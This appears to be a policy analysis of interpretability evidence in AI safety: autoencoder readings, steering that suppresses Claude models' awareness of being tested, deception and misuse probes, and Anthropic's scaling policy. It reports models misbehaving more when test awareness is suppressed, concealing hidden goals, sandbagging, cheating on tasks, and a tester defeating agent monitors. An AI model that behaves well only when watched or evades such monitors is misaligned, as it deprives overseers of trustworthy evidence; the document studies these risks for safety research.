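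The most useful next step would be a blind trial on many model organisms, mixed with similar models that have no planted flaw. The organisms should come from different original models and hide different motives, and the auditors should fix the layer and the sampling rule beforehand. Success would justify a temporary restriction based on an NLA reading alone, and a low enough false-positive rate could eventually justify a halt.

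Claims about motives need their own test. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) built some in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. In one, an NLA's explanation has to show whether a misleading hint caused a model's wrong answer, which the researchers can check by removing the hint. They also changed the NLA to read several layers and earlier positions, and briefly rewarded true claims at the end of training. These changes improved results on most of their tests, but not on the hint test. Longer training made some other scores worse, so validation of one version of an NLA may not hold for the next.

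Anthropic could supply further evidence from its own audits. In most of the published cases, an NLA reading led to a finding, but the cases don't show how many other readings the auditors pursued and rejected. A log of every NLA reading that prompted an investigation, with the outcome, would give a first estimate of how often these readings are right about real models.

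## Suppressing a model's awareness of being tested

An NLA description can suggest that a model suspects it is being tested, but it can't show whether the suspicion changes the model's behavior. Researchers can investigate that by steering. They suppress an internal pattern linked to the suspicion, repeat the alignment tests and see whether the model behaves worse. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. In April 2026 it used a later version of the experiment in its argument that Claude Mythos Preview posed very little risk from misalignment. It admitted that it had no direct evidence that the method would reliably detect such misalignment.

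### How the experiment works

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes two ways to find a pattern to suppress. The first uses a pair of prompts that differ mainly in whether they describe a test. In one pair, the first prompt described the assistant as being tested in a simulated conversation, and the second described it as talking with a user. The researchers recorded the model's activations at the end of each prompt and subtracted one set from the other. The second is to choose sparse autoencoder features, such as one Anthropic named "fake or suspicious content".

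The researchers then push the activations away from that pattern at every token while the model takes the test. Pushing too gently changes nothing and pushing too hard produces nonsense, so Anthropic tuned the strength by trial and error and discarded garbled transcripts. It also repeated the tests with random patterns, because any disturbance might make a model behave worse.

If misbehaviour rises when the model's awareness of being tested is suppressed, but not under random steering, its good behaviour probably depended partly on recognising the test. If misbehaviour doesn't rise, the model may be sound, or the suppression may have left its suspicion of being tested largely intact.

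### Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic tried suppressing fourteen patterns in Sonnet 4.5, ten derived from features and four from pairs of prompts. The main test was a set of 100 honeypots, invented scenarios that give a model a tempting opportunity to misbehave. The table compares Sonnet 4.5's normal behaviour with its worst result under suppression and with the behaviour of its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4.

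| Test | Sonnet 4.5 said it might be a test | Misaligned actions, normal | Misaligned actions, worst pattern | Sonnet 4, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0 | 8–9% | About 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0 | A few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0 | 0 | Not reported |

Suppressing most of the patterns either left the rate of misaligned actions in the honeypot tests at zero or raised it to between 1% and 5%. Suppressing ten random features caused no misaligned actions, so the rise probably wasn't a side effect of disturbing the model. This control is less convincing for the patterns from prompt pairs, because Anthropic matched the random features in size to the other features but not to those patterns.

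In one honeypot, the model played an assistant that had been leaking company techniques to students and had a chance to delete the evidence unnoticed. It normally refused, without mentioning a test. When Anthropic suppressed one of the testing patterns, the model deleted the evidence. This suggests that unspoken awareness of being tested had contributed to the refusal. But the steered model didn't reason about the deletion first, although it usually does reason when misbehaving, and Anthropic acknowledged that steering might simply have impaired its thinking.

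Anthropic also found some evidence in the model's behaviour without suppression. In 1,000 responses from an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, four of the features weakly predicted which responses would be misaligned, even among those that never mentioned a test. During training, the same features had become more active on misalignment tests. The earlier version was also more sensitive to suppression, and in some cases its rate of misaligned actions was higher than Sonnet 4's.

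Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depended partly on evaluation awareness. It noted that this need not involve strategic deception, since recognising a test could remind the model of its principles. It was reassured that the steered model still did no worse than Sonnet 4. But Anthropic didn't steer Sonnet 4, whose score may also have depended on recognising tests, so the two models weren't compared under the same conditions.

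### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic suppressed three patterns in Mythos Preview: one for recognising a test, one for being monitored and one for behaving differently when observed. It used about the highest suppression strength that didn't noticeably degrade the output. The random controls came from pairs of sentences about neutral subjects, such as a train arriving or leaving.

Misaligned behaviour rose moderately in simulated audits but stayed below the normal rates for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The largest increase was in cooperation with users who wanted to misuse the model. Deception rose slightly, though no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it, and the effects on power-seeking and self-preservation were limited. This resembles the Sonnet 4.5 audits, in which the steered model followed harmful instructions more often but didn't start pursuing its own goals.

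Anthropic ran these experiments on an early version of Mythos Preview. Since suppression affected the two versions of Sonnet 4.5 quite differently, the results may not hold for the released version of Mythos Preview.

### Whether suppression removes the awareness

The most direct way to validate the method is to build a model that behaves differently when tested and see whether steering removes the difference. Hua and colleagues did this in 2025. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports that they trained a model to add type hints (notes on what kind of data a piece of code handles) during evaluation but not in deployment. Steering the model towards deployment reduced its use of type hints. This shows that steering can work on a model whose behaviour depends on whether it thinks it is being tested. But the behaviour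 was harmless, and the researchers had trained the model to treat any contact with a fictional evaluation company as a test.

Donnelly and colleagues built a model organism that relies on more natural cues. They trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to put a "§" in its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation and to stop mentioning evaluations in its reasoning. They then steered it towards deployment with a pattern built from Hua and colleagues' prompts. On a set of harmful requests, the share of answers with the mark fell from 5% to 0.2%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, it fell only from 99.7% to 90.6%, so steering left most of the awareness in place where the cues were strong. Adding a sentence to the prompt saying that this was not an evaluation reduced the share to below 1% on every test they tried it on.

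The experiment involved one fairly small model, and its mark responded mainly to the look of exam questions, not to signs of a safety test. A frontier model might also be less likely than this one to believe a prompt saying that nobody was testing it. Still, the result is a reason for caution about tests that a model easily recognises, such as the honeypots that Sonnet 4.5 flagged as tests more than 80% of the time.

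Checking whether suppression has worked on a real model is harder. In both of Anthropic's experiments, the model mentioned tests less often, but a model can stop mentioning a test and still recognise it. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked Claude models after an interaction whether it had been an evaluation, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of the tests and its predecessor 12.5%. Yet Opus 4.6 raised the subject unprompted 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for its predecessor. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) therefore measures unprompted mentions and recognition separately, and uses transcripts of the institute's own coding work as examples of real deployment.

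Other research also finds a gap between recognising a test and mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that six open models distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones internally, but that this internal distinction barely predicted which prompts would make a model mention a test. Steering the models towards evaluation made such mentions more common, but steering them towards deployment didn't consistently make them rarer, which is unsurprising because there were almost none to begin with.

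The patterns may also affect more than awareness. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), steering a model with features related to sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) raised its evaluation awareness about as much as steering with features related to scheming. If awareness and sycophancy overlap inside a model, suppressing one may change the other. Anthropic likewise could not rule out that its patterns combined evaluation awareness with good behaviour itself, though it thought this unlikely because the prompts it used didn't mention good or bad conduct.

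### METR's objection

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, criticised Anthropic's alignment tests a month before the Mythos Preview release. It was reviewing Anthropic's report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage the company or others. Anthropic had argued that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the alignment assessment, partly because the company generated many of the test scenarios afresh for each run.

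METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) answered that a model could probably recognise these scenarios as artificial, so their results were "not very informative" unless Anthropic also studied how often the model recognised them and how that changed its behaviour. METR doubted that the assessment was sensitive enough, partly because it had missed some milder misconduct. METR itself found, for example, 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, though the checks were not identical. METR also complained that Anthropic never said what kind or amount of misaligned behaviour would count as evidence of dangerous goals.

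METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6's misalignment was very low, though not negligible. It said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic had the right to veto the review, but METR reports that the process led it to reword only one minor point.

### The Mythos Preview risk argument

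Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published with Mythos Preview on 7 April, lists three mitigations for evaluation awareness: evidence from monitored use of the model inside Anthropic, the steering experiment, and more realistic audits that let the model use real tools. Anthropic largely didn't rely on the audits because it had not measured how much realism the tools added. It judged that the other two mitigations were enough to make it unlikely that evaluation awareness had undermined its conclusions.

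The main supporting evidence came from internal use. Anthropic staff had used versions of the model for real tasks since 24 February, mostly coding and research. The main risks in the update, such as sabotaging safety research or planting flaws in code, would arise in the same kind of work. So if the model misbehaved only when it believed the situation was real, internal use would give it many opportunities to do so.

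Anthropic relied on simulated audits to test extreme or hostile scenarios, which rarely arise in internal use. It relied on steering for "some evidence" that the model was not behaving well in these audits merely because it recognised a test. It cited Hua and colleagues in support, but said that nobody had shown that their result applied to its own setting. It also had not used steering in its most realistic audits.

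Steering added little where internal use was informative. In the extreme scenarios, internal use couldn't confirm the steering result, so the evidence came largely from steering, an unvalidated method. Nobody has measured steering's sensitivity, so a clean result might be very weak evidence, as with NLAs.

Some misbehaviour did increase. Anthropic called the increase modest but gave no threshold above which it would have reached a different conclusion. METR's complaint about the Opus 4.6 report applies here too.

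Evidence from internal use comes too late to inform the decision to begin that use. For that decision, Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review, its first of this kind. Once internal use begins, the evidence depends on the quality of the monitoring. METR had recommended raising the coverage of internal coding sessions from 10% to nearly 100%, and by April automated monitors covered most of the model's internal work as an agent, not counting training and tests. The monitors flagged several of the most serious incidents involving early versions. But when a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat them, the best strategy escaped detection nearly every time. Anthropic thought the model was unlikely to exploit such weaknesses unless somebody told it about them.

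### Testing the audit on models with known flaws

Anthropic also checks its audits by running them on model organisms. The risk update reports four such exercises, but its notes describe five, including the latest.

In the first, human investigators found the hidden flaw in a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, the only organism that Anthropic worked hard to make difficult to detect. In the second, an automated auditor working alone identified seven of the ten odd behaviours that researchers had induced in Claude Sonnet 3.5 through its instructions. One of the three it missed was a tendency to hold back effort on research, one of the risks in the update.

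The third exercise involved four versions of Claude Sonnet 4 that had become subtly misaligned in a realistic training process. The automated audit rated each as worse than its comparison model, and a brief manual review found worrying deception in all four. The review also found some deception in the four comparison models, which Anthropic attributes to how it trained them. In the fourth exercise, a person working with an automated agent identified three saboteur models based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and flagged neither of two benign models. Two benign models give almost no evidence about false positives, because a method that wrongly flags half of all benign models would still pass both a quarter of the time.

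The audit failed in the latest exercise. Anthropic had trained a model to put bugs into code, a behaviour that appeared only after the model had worked through several sessions that shared a memory file. The auditors never created those conditions, so they saw nothing wrong. Anthropic's monitoring system did detect the harmful behaviour, and its training monitors flagged the data used to create the model.

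Anthropic considers this consistent with its earlier claim that an audit can miss behaviour that rarely or never occurs in the audit or in internal use. It adds that a real model with the same flaw would do no harm under current internal use, because staff don't use the model in the way that triggers the flaw. A new tool or way of working could trigger it, and the monitors would then have to catch the behaviour as it happened.

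As Anthropic describes them, none of the five exercises tested whether steering exposes a model that behaves well only because it recognises a test. Steering would probably not have exposed the memory-file model, since its misbehaviour depended on a particular working arrangement rather than on the absence of tests.

### Developments since April 2026

Evaluation awareness has become easier to observe in some newer models. Anthropic reported in June that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that tests and real use seemed largely distinguishable from its internal representations. The effects on behaviour were still modest, but Anthropic considered the trend worth watching closely. Anthropic also wrote on its Alignment Science Blog that it chose its main case studies of misbehaviour from transcripts in which the model did not say it was being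 tested, but warned that this precaution was far from enough.

Anthropic also raised its overall rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in a Risk Report published on 14 August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In the later system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations, and did not give a steering result as a reason.

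### The duties that followed, and those that should

After the Sonnet 4.5 result, Anthropic repeated the experiment on other tests and an earlier version of the model, published the figures and called for more realistic evaluations. It still released the model. Anthropic did less after the Mythos Preview result. It recorded the increase in misbehaviour and then counted the experiment among its reasons for confidence. Neither steering result led Anthropic to restrict or halt anything.

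Investigation was the right response to the Sonnet 4.5 result, and it should always be required when misbehaviour rises well beyond the random controls. Such a result is stronger than an NLA description in one way, because the model has done something wrong. But it did so while researchers were interfering with its computation, so the developer should look for the same behaviour without steering. The developer could rewrite the affected tests to be more realistic and search the logs of internal use for similar cases. It should also repeat the experiment on the version it plans to release. If the behaviour appears without steering, the developer can justify a restriction or a halt without relying on the steering result.

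The risk update used steering mainly for reassurance. Under the FDA's objective-intent test, that use would count as diagnostic, no matter how candid Anthropic was about the missing evidence. Until someone measures the method's sensitivity, a developer should publish a result that shows no problem but give it no weight in a release decision.

To measure it, researchers would need model organisms that do serious harm only when they conclude that nobody is testing them. Some should detect tests from obvious cues and others from subtle ones, since Donnelly and colleagues found that steering is much less effective when the cues are strong. The trial should otherwise follow the blind design suggested for NLAs. Anthropic already builds model organisms to test its audits, so it could include some of these in its next exercise.

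## Activation probes for deception and for misuse

AI developers use deception probes to detect signs that a model is misleading someone, and misuse probes to detect signs that a user wants help with something dangerous, such as a cyberattack. Anthropic has run a misuse probe on a month of real traffic as the first step towards refusing requests, but nobody has shown that a deception probe works on the kind of deception that worries safety researchers most. Although a misuse probe doesn't measure whether the model is misaligned, its record shows what a probe needs before its flags can have automatic consequences.

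### Learning from instructed lies

A widely reused deception probe comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They trained it on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving rebuilt the probe at the UK AI Security Institute. The training examples were short factual statements, each cut off five words before its end, that followed an instruction to be honest or to deceive. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which adapts the method, explains that leaving out the end should help a probe learn to detect dishonest intent rather than false text.

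Apollo then tested the probe on situations unlike its training data. In one, a model acting as a stock trader hides its insider trading from its manager. In another, a model deliberately does badly on a safety test. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), a plain logistic regression worked better than the alternatives, including sparse autoencoder features. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives the probe's AUROC as 0.96 to 0.999. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive reply scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

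Apollo also reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a false-positive rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this result only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code, which set the cutoff from the scores of individual tokens instead of whole replies. With the cutoff corrected, detection on a role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%. AUROC doesn't involve a cutoff, so it could not have revealed the mistake.

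Other probes show a much wider gap between ranking and detection. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes a probe for detecting when AI agents falsify their results, which had an AUROC of 0.979 but caught only 56.8% of the deceptive runs at a false-positive rate of 2%, and 18.9% at 1%. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested a probe that predicts whether an agent will obey a malicious instruction planted in its data. Its AUROC was 0.92, but at a cutoff meant to allow a 5% false-positive rate, it caught none of the 38 unsafe cases.

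Gao therefore separates three claims that a probe's developer might make. The weakest is that the activations contain relevant information. A stronger claim is that the activations improve on predictions from the visible text. The strongest is that an alarm with a fixed cutoff works in the setting where people will use it. Gao's results did not support the strongest claim in any of the four settings tested.

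### Whether the examples show deception at all

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) raise a more basic problem in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They argue that researchers don't have enough clear examples of either strategic deception or honesty to measure a detector's errors. Deception is strategic when the model tries to create a false belief in someone in order to achieve something. All three work at Google DeepMind, and Chughtai had also worked on Apollo's probe.

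Some apparent deception may be only a reflex. A stick insect fools predators without intending to, and a model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice may have learned only to respond to the name, without any plan for what Alice will believe. A researcher has to change the circumstances and see whether the behaviour adapts to distinguish a reflex from intentional deception.

Role-play makes the labels even less certain. In the insider-trading test, the model plays a trading bot called Alpha and may treat the whole exchange as fiction. Smith and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to guess the jobs of the people who wrote prompts for MASK, a benchmark of honesty. It often guessed that they were AI safety researchers or machine-learning engineers, which it seldom did for prompts from real applications.

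A prompt may also change what the model believes. When a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, the researchers found it very hard to make Gemini say otherwise. They concluded that the prompt had probably changed Gemini's belief about its identity. In that case, "I am Qwen" is an error rather than a lie, and a good deception detector should ignore it.

Smith and colleagues consider several ways around these problems and think all of them help but none is sufficient. For example, researchers who took their labels from the model's written reasoning would label every unspoken deception as honest, and a probe that recognised only written scheming would get a perfect score.

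They conclude that a developer needs evidence that a detector works before taking costly steps in response to it, including deeper investigation. This seems right for pausing a deployment but too strict for investigation. In the earlier worked example, a second test was worthwhile once the estimated chance of misalignment passed about 6%, and a signal from a probe with modest evidence behind it can raise the estimate that far.

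### Better labels and mixed results in 2026

Cooney and colleagues tried to build examples with more trustworthy labels. They trained 13 model organisms that state a hidden belief in their written reasoning and deny it in their answers. One believes that the user is a woman. To check that this was more than a memorised line, they gave it tasks in which the belief mattered, such as a French translation in which word endings depend on the speaker's gender.

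The Apollo-style probe's balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity, where 50% is chance) was 85% on instructed lies but only 52% on the model organisms. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so the activations still contained some information about lying, but a cutoff set on ordinary chat no longer separated lies from honest answers. A new probe that reads the model's reply to the question "did you lie?" reached 65%. A language model that read the written reasoning reached 82%, partly because the researchers had used that reasoning to choose the examples. Cooney and colleagues think current detectors might contribute to a wider audit but can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

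A probe can learn something that merely accompanies lying in its training data. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) separated truth from obedience to instructions, the likelihood of the wording, and the beliefs of a character the model is playing. In one test, the model was told to answer in square brackets, but the correct answer was in round brackets, "(13)", and the wrong answer was in square ones, "[11]". Each of the eight earlier probes failed at least one of the three tests. A new probe, trained on data designed to avoid these confusions, passed all three.

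*The Truth Was Never Gone* also finds that a probe's performance depends on its training data. When a model had learned to deceive, probes trained only on compliant contexts ranked true and false answers almost exactly backwards, while probes trained on both compliant and deceptive contexts ranked them perfectly. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) recommends a separate probe for each type of deception. On one dataset, matching the probe to the type raised its AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697, which is still weak for a detector.

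The strongest recent result comes from the research organisation FAR.AI. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) looked for "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes are false, instead of trying to detect intent. They assembled 163,016 transcripts, most of which make the truth clear from context. They then trained larger probes that combine information from several layers and many tokens.

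These probes reached an AUROC of up to 0.987 on agents with secret instructions to pursue a harmful side task. At a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe on the largest Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a language model that read the agent's actions. However, the researchers set the cutoffs on the test data, so cutoffs chosen in advance might do worse.

The probes also detected lies about hidden goals, which partly reverses the result from the UK AI Security Institute. Hollinsworth and colleagues used seven of the institute's model organisms and built an eighth. The AUROC was above 0.9 for five of the eight, just over 0.8 for two, and 0.63 for one that underperforms on mathematics. But a much simpler method did about as well. Comparing how likely the model was to answer "yes" or "no" when asked if it had been truthful gave a median AUROC of 0.913,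 against 0.908 for the probe. The researchers kept only the lies that a monitor had recognised from the written reasoning, so deception that does not appear there remains largely untested.

The eighth organism shows how such a probe can miss a hidden goal. This model steers enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider but behaves normally with free users. When the model denied this goal, the probe caught 94% of the denials to enterprise customers at a 2% false-positive rate, but only 2% of the same denials to free users, no higher than the rate at which it flagged honest answers. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the persona the model adopts with free users may not "believe" that it has the goal. The probe would give almost no warning to an auditor who spoke to the model only as a free user.

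### Screening requests to Gemini and Claude

Misuse probes have an easier target than deception probes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's probes for prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. Harmless requests can look similar, such as a student's question about how a famous data breach happened, but security experts can usually tell them apart by reading them. Experts labelled short examples of both kinds, and the researchers added synthetic conversations.

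Kramár and colleagues tested their probes on inputs that differed from the training data. The table compares a simple linear probe, the probe they selected, and Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text.

| Test inputs | Simple probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts, wrongly flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions, wrongly flagged | 11% | 6.7% | 14% |
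| Short harmful requests, missed | 14% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Harmful requests in very long prompts, missed | 99% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversations that gradually turn harmful, missed | 63% | 26% | 14% |
| Harmful requests disguised to evade detection, missed | 48% | 42% | 21% |

The simple probe averages its score over the whole prompt, so a short harmful request barely changes the average when there are hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens. The selected probe instead takes the highest score from any run of ten tokens. This solved the problem with long prompts even though the probe was trained only on short ones. Conversations and disguised requests remained difficult, and no method was best on every kind of input.

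To choose the cutoff, Google DeepMind's researchers weighted a wrong flag on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack, and 25 times as heavily as a wrong flag on a harmless security question. These weights play the same role as the ratio of harms and benefits in the threshold for halting a model. The researchers could set them beforehand because they knew roughly how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

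The probe can also be paired with a language model, Gemini, which classifies only the prompts whose probe scores are neither very high nor very low. Sending Gemini about 8% of prompts produced fewer errors than either method alone, although the margins of error were wide. Google DeepMind used these findings when it put misuse probes into the public versions of Gemini.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system in which a probe checks for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons while Claude writes its answer. If the probe's score passes a cutoff, the exchange goes to a separate classifier, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 that reads the text. The system then combines the two scores with nearly equal weight to decide whether to refuse, so it never blocks an exchange on the probe's flag alone.

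Anthropic ran this system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the whole system marked 0.05% for refusal, or about one in 110 escalated exchanges. If the probe's flag alone had blocked answers, Claude would have refused more than one exchange in twenty. Anthropic estimates that the two-stage system adds about 1% to computation.

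The second stage provides fairly good confirmation, but it is not fully independent of the probe. The probe's scores correlated less with the text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores did with each other, which suggests that the probe uses somewhat different evidence. But the probe's score also counts towards the final decision, so its mistakes can influence both stages.

The refusal rate also limits the false-positive rate. Since nearly all traffic is presumably harmless, a system that refuses 0.05% of it can't wrongly refuse much more than 0.05% of harmless exchanges, even if every refusal is a mistake. The traffic doesn't show how many dangerous exchanges got through. To assess that, Anthropic relied on paid testers, who spent about 1,700 hours trying to defeat the system and found one serious weakness.

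Anthropic has since extended probes to cyberattacks. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the company was using them to detect misuse of Claude Opus 4.6 in real time, and that it could block malicious traffic. In Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026), the company warned that blocking would "create friction for legitimate research and some defensive work". False positives do more harm here than for weapons questions, because many people who ask how an attack works are trying to prevent one.

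### Why misuse probes can have automatic consequences

Misuse probes have several advantages that have little to do with how they read activations. Experts can label the examples. The probes run constantly, so a developer can compare their flags with a stronger check thousands of times a day and notice when performance changes. A wrongful refusal also does little harm, since the user loses one answer and can ask again.

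A response that does little harm when mistaken can be worthwhile even if most flags are wrong. Suppose one exchange in 10,000 is dangerous, and a system refuses 0.05% of all exchanges, including every dangerous one. Four out of five refusals are then mistakes. But if answering a dangerous request is 1,000 times worse than refusing a harmless one, refusal is justified whenever the chance of danger exceeds about 0.1%, and here it is 20%. The same 20% would only just reach the threshold for halting a whole model in the earlier example.

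A probe for hidden misalignment lacks all of these advantages when a developer uses it to decide whether to release a model. No one has a collection of naturally misaligned frontier models to label. A developer releases a few models a year, so it can't learn the error rate from experience. Gao calculates that certifying a cutoff with at most 5% false alarms, at 95% confidence, takes at least 59 independent harmless cases. Anthropic could collect that many harmless exchanges almost immediately, but a developer judging whole models would need 59 models that it knew to be sound. Wrongly halting a release also affects every customer, and wrongly approving one may do irreversible damage.

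The same deception probe is better suited to monitoring an agent's individual actions. It runs often, and the developer can respond with little disruption by holding one action while a stronger monitor or a person checks it. The labels are still imperfect, because the agents in the tests were instructed to commit sabotage. False alarms also accumulate over long tasks, and Hollinsworth and colleagues had to ask the agent a more specific question to limit them.

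### What each probe's record justifies

The evidence on misuse probes supports automatically restricting a single exchange, provided that a second classifier examines the exchange before anything is blocked. Very high probe scores might justify skipping the second classifier, as in Google DeepMind's design, if the developer has measured how often such scores are wrong on its own traffic. The evidence supports these restrictions only for the kind of misuse and the kinds of input tested. A probe that works well for weapons questions would need new evidence before a developer used it to block security research, and much more before anyone used it to judge the model's honesty.

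For deception by agents, the evidence so far justifies automatically sending flagged actions to a stronger monitor and briefly holding those that would be hard to undo. The developer should first measure false alarms per task on its own agents. Whether to cancel the task or withdraw the agent should depend on the stronger monitor's result.

When a deception probe flags a model that denies having a hidden goal, the developer should record the result and investigate. The best result from Hollinsworth and colleagues seems at first to justify a stronger response. With 94% sensitivity, a 2% false-positive rate and a 1% base rate, a flag would mean about a 32% chance of misalignment. That is above the 20% threshold for halting, but below the 47% threshold that applied when the developer could run a decent second test first.

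But those error rates are for a question about one particular goal, and a real auditor doesn't know which goal to ask about. If the auditor asks about 30 possible goals and the errors are independent, the probe will wrongly flag a sound model about 45% of the time. A flag on any of the 30 questions then means only about a 2% chance of misalignment, which is too low to make even the second test worthwhile. The auditor could raise the cutoff to reduce false flags, but would catch fewer lies.

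The investigation should therefore start with simple checks, such as repeating the question in different words and contexts, and move to more demanding ones only if the signal persists. As with NLAs and steering, a clean result should not count in the release decision, because the organism that hid its goal from free users would have passed too.

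## What developers' safety policies require when a signal appears

When NLA readings suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 had fixed on the wrong idea of a user's first language, Anthropic chose to investigate, but its safety policy did not specifically require it to. The safety policies published by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are triggered mainly by what a model can do rather than by what researchers find inside it. Anthropic's policy comes closest to imposing a duty about interpretability, since it requires the company to publish the results of its alignment evaluations, but it lets the company decide what to do about them.

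### Commitments, goals and recommendations at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Some of its parts bind the company much more firmly than others.

| Part of the policy | Status | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Reports | Commitment | A public assessment every three to six months, including alignment evaluations and their results |
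| Frontier Safety Roadmap | Commitment to keep one, but its goals are "not hard commitments" | Progress on alignment, security, safeguards and policy, which Anthropic grades in public |
| Industry-wide recommendations | Anthropic doesn't promise to follow them alone | A strong argument that AI systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Commitments related to competitors | Commitment, but only in certain scenarios | Delaying development and deployment |

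The word "interpretability" appears once in Anthropic's policy, in a list of plans for models that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research. One plan is to perform "systematic alignment assessments" that meaningfully incorporate mechanistic interpretability. According to a footnote, the list only summarises plans made elsewhere. Most of the firm commitments are in the sections on Risk Reports and governance, where the word doesn't appear, so this item presumably comes from the Roadmap and is a goal rather than a commitment. Even if it were a commitment, it would require Anthropic to use interpretability but not to act on the findings.

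The policy's separate threshold for misalignment depends on whether people rely on the system heavily, whether it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and whether it could plausibly carry out serious sabotage. A model can therefore cross the threshold without any sign of being misaligned. Beyond that threshold, Anthropic recommends that the developer argue that the system will not carry out such sabotage. An alarming interpretability reading would count against that argument, but would not trigger a particular duty.

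The advantage of this approach is that a developer can't dismiss a reading merely because the method is unproven, since the developer still has to show that the model is safe. But the developer also judges whether a reading undermines its own safety argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses four claims to support its conclusion that unknown severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". One relies on the alignment assessment. The others rely on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training processes, and the way Anthropic trained the models in question. In Bayesian terms, those three help set the base rate, and the assessment updates it. A strong enough reading should change the conclusion even if the other three claims hold, but the policy doesn't specify a probability at which the conclusion must change.

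The policy creates something like a duty to record, because a Risk Report must document alignment evaluations, their results and, where appropriate, other evidence that Anthropic considered. If Anthropic determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater misalignment risks than any it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. An interpretability finding could lead to that determination. Anthropic also promises to put significant effort into investigating "the case for risk", but this promise isn't tied to any particular finding.

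Under the policy, a signal does not automatically lead to a restriction or a halt. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what happens to the model. They normally inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, only afterwards. However, the board and the trust must approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on competitors' models being just as risky.

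### The dropped pause commitment

Anthropic's earlier *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) promised more. It described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. That promise also depended on capabilities. Anthropic (2026) explained in February that a model able to fully automate entry-level research work, the lower of the company's two thresholds for AI research, would have required a written case identifying the main misalignment risks and explaining how the company had mitigated them.

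Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February, replaced the unconditional promise. The stated reason, repeated in version 3.4, is a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier.

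Anthropic now commits to delay in two scenarios, both involving "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make the same argument. It will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

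Neither scenario covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, which may well be the most likely situation. Anthropic has not promised to stop if it finds strong evidence of misalignment during such a race. It says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases outside the two scenarios, and version 3.1 made explicit that the company remains free to do so.

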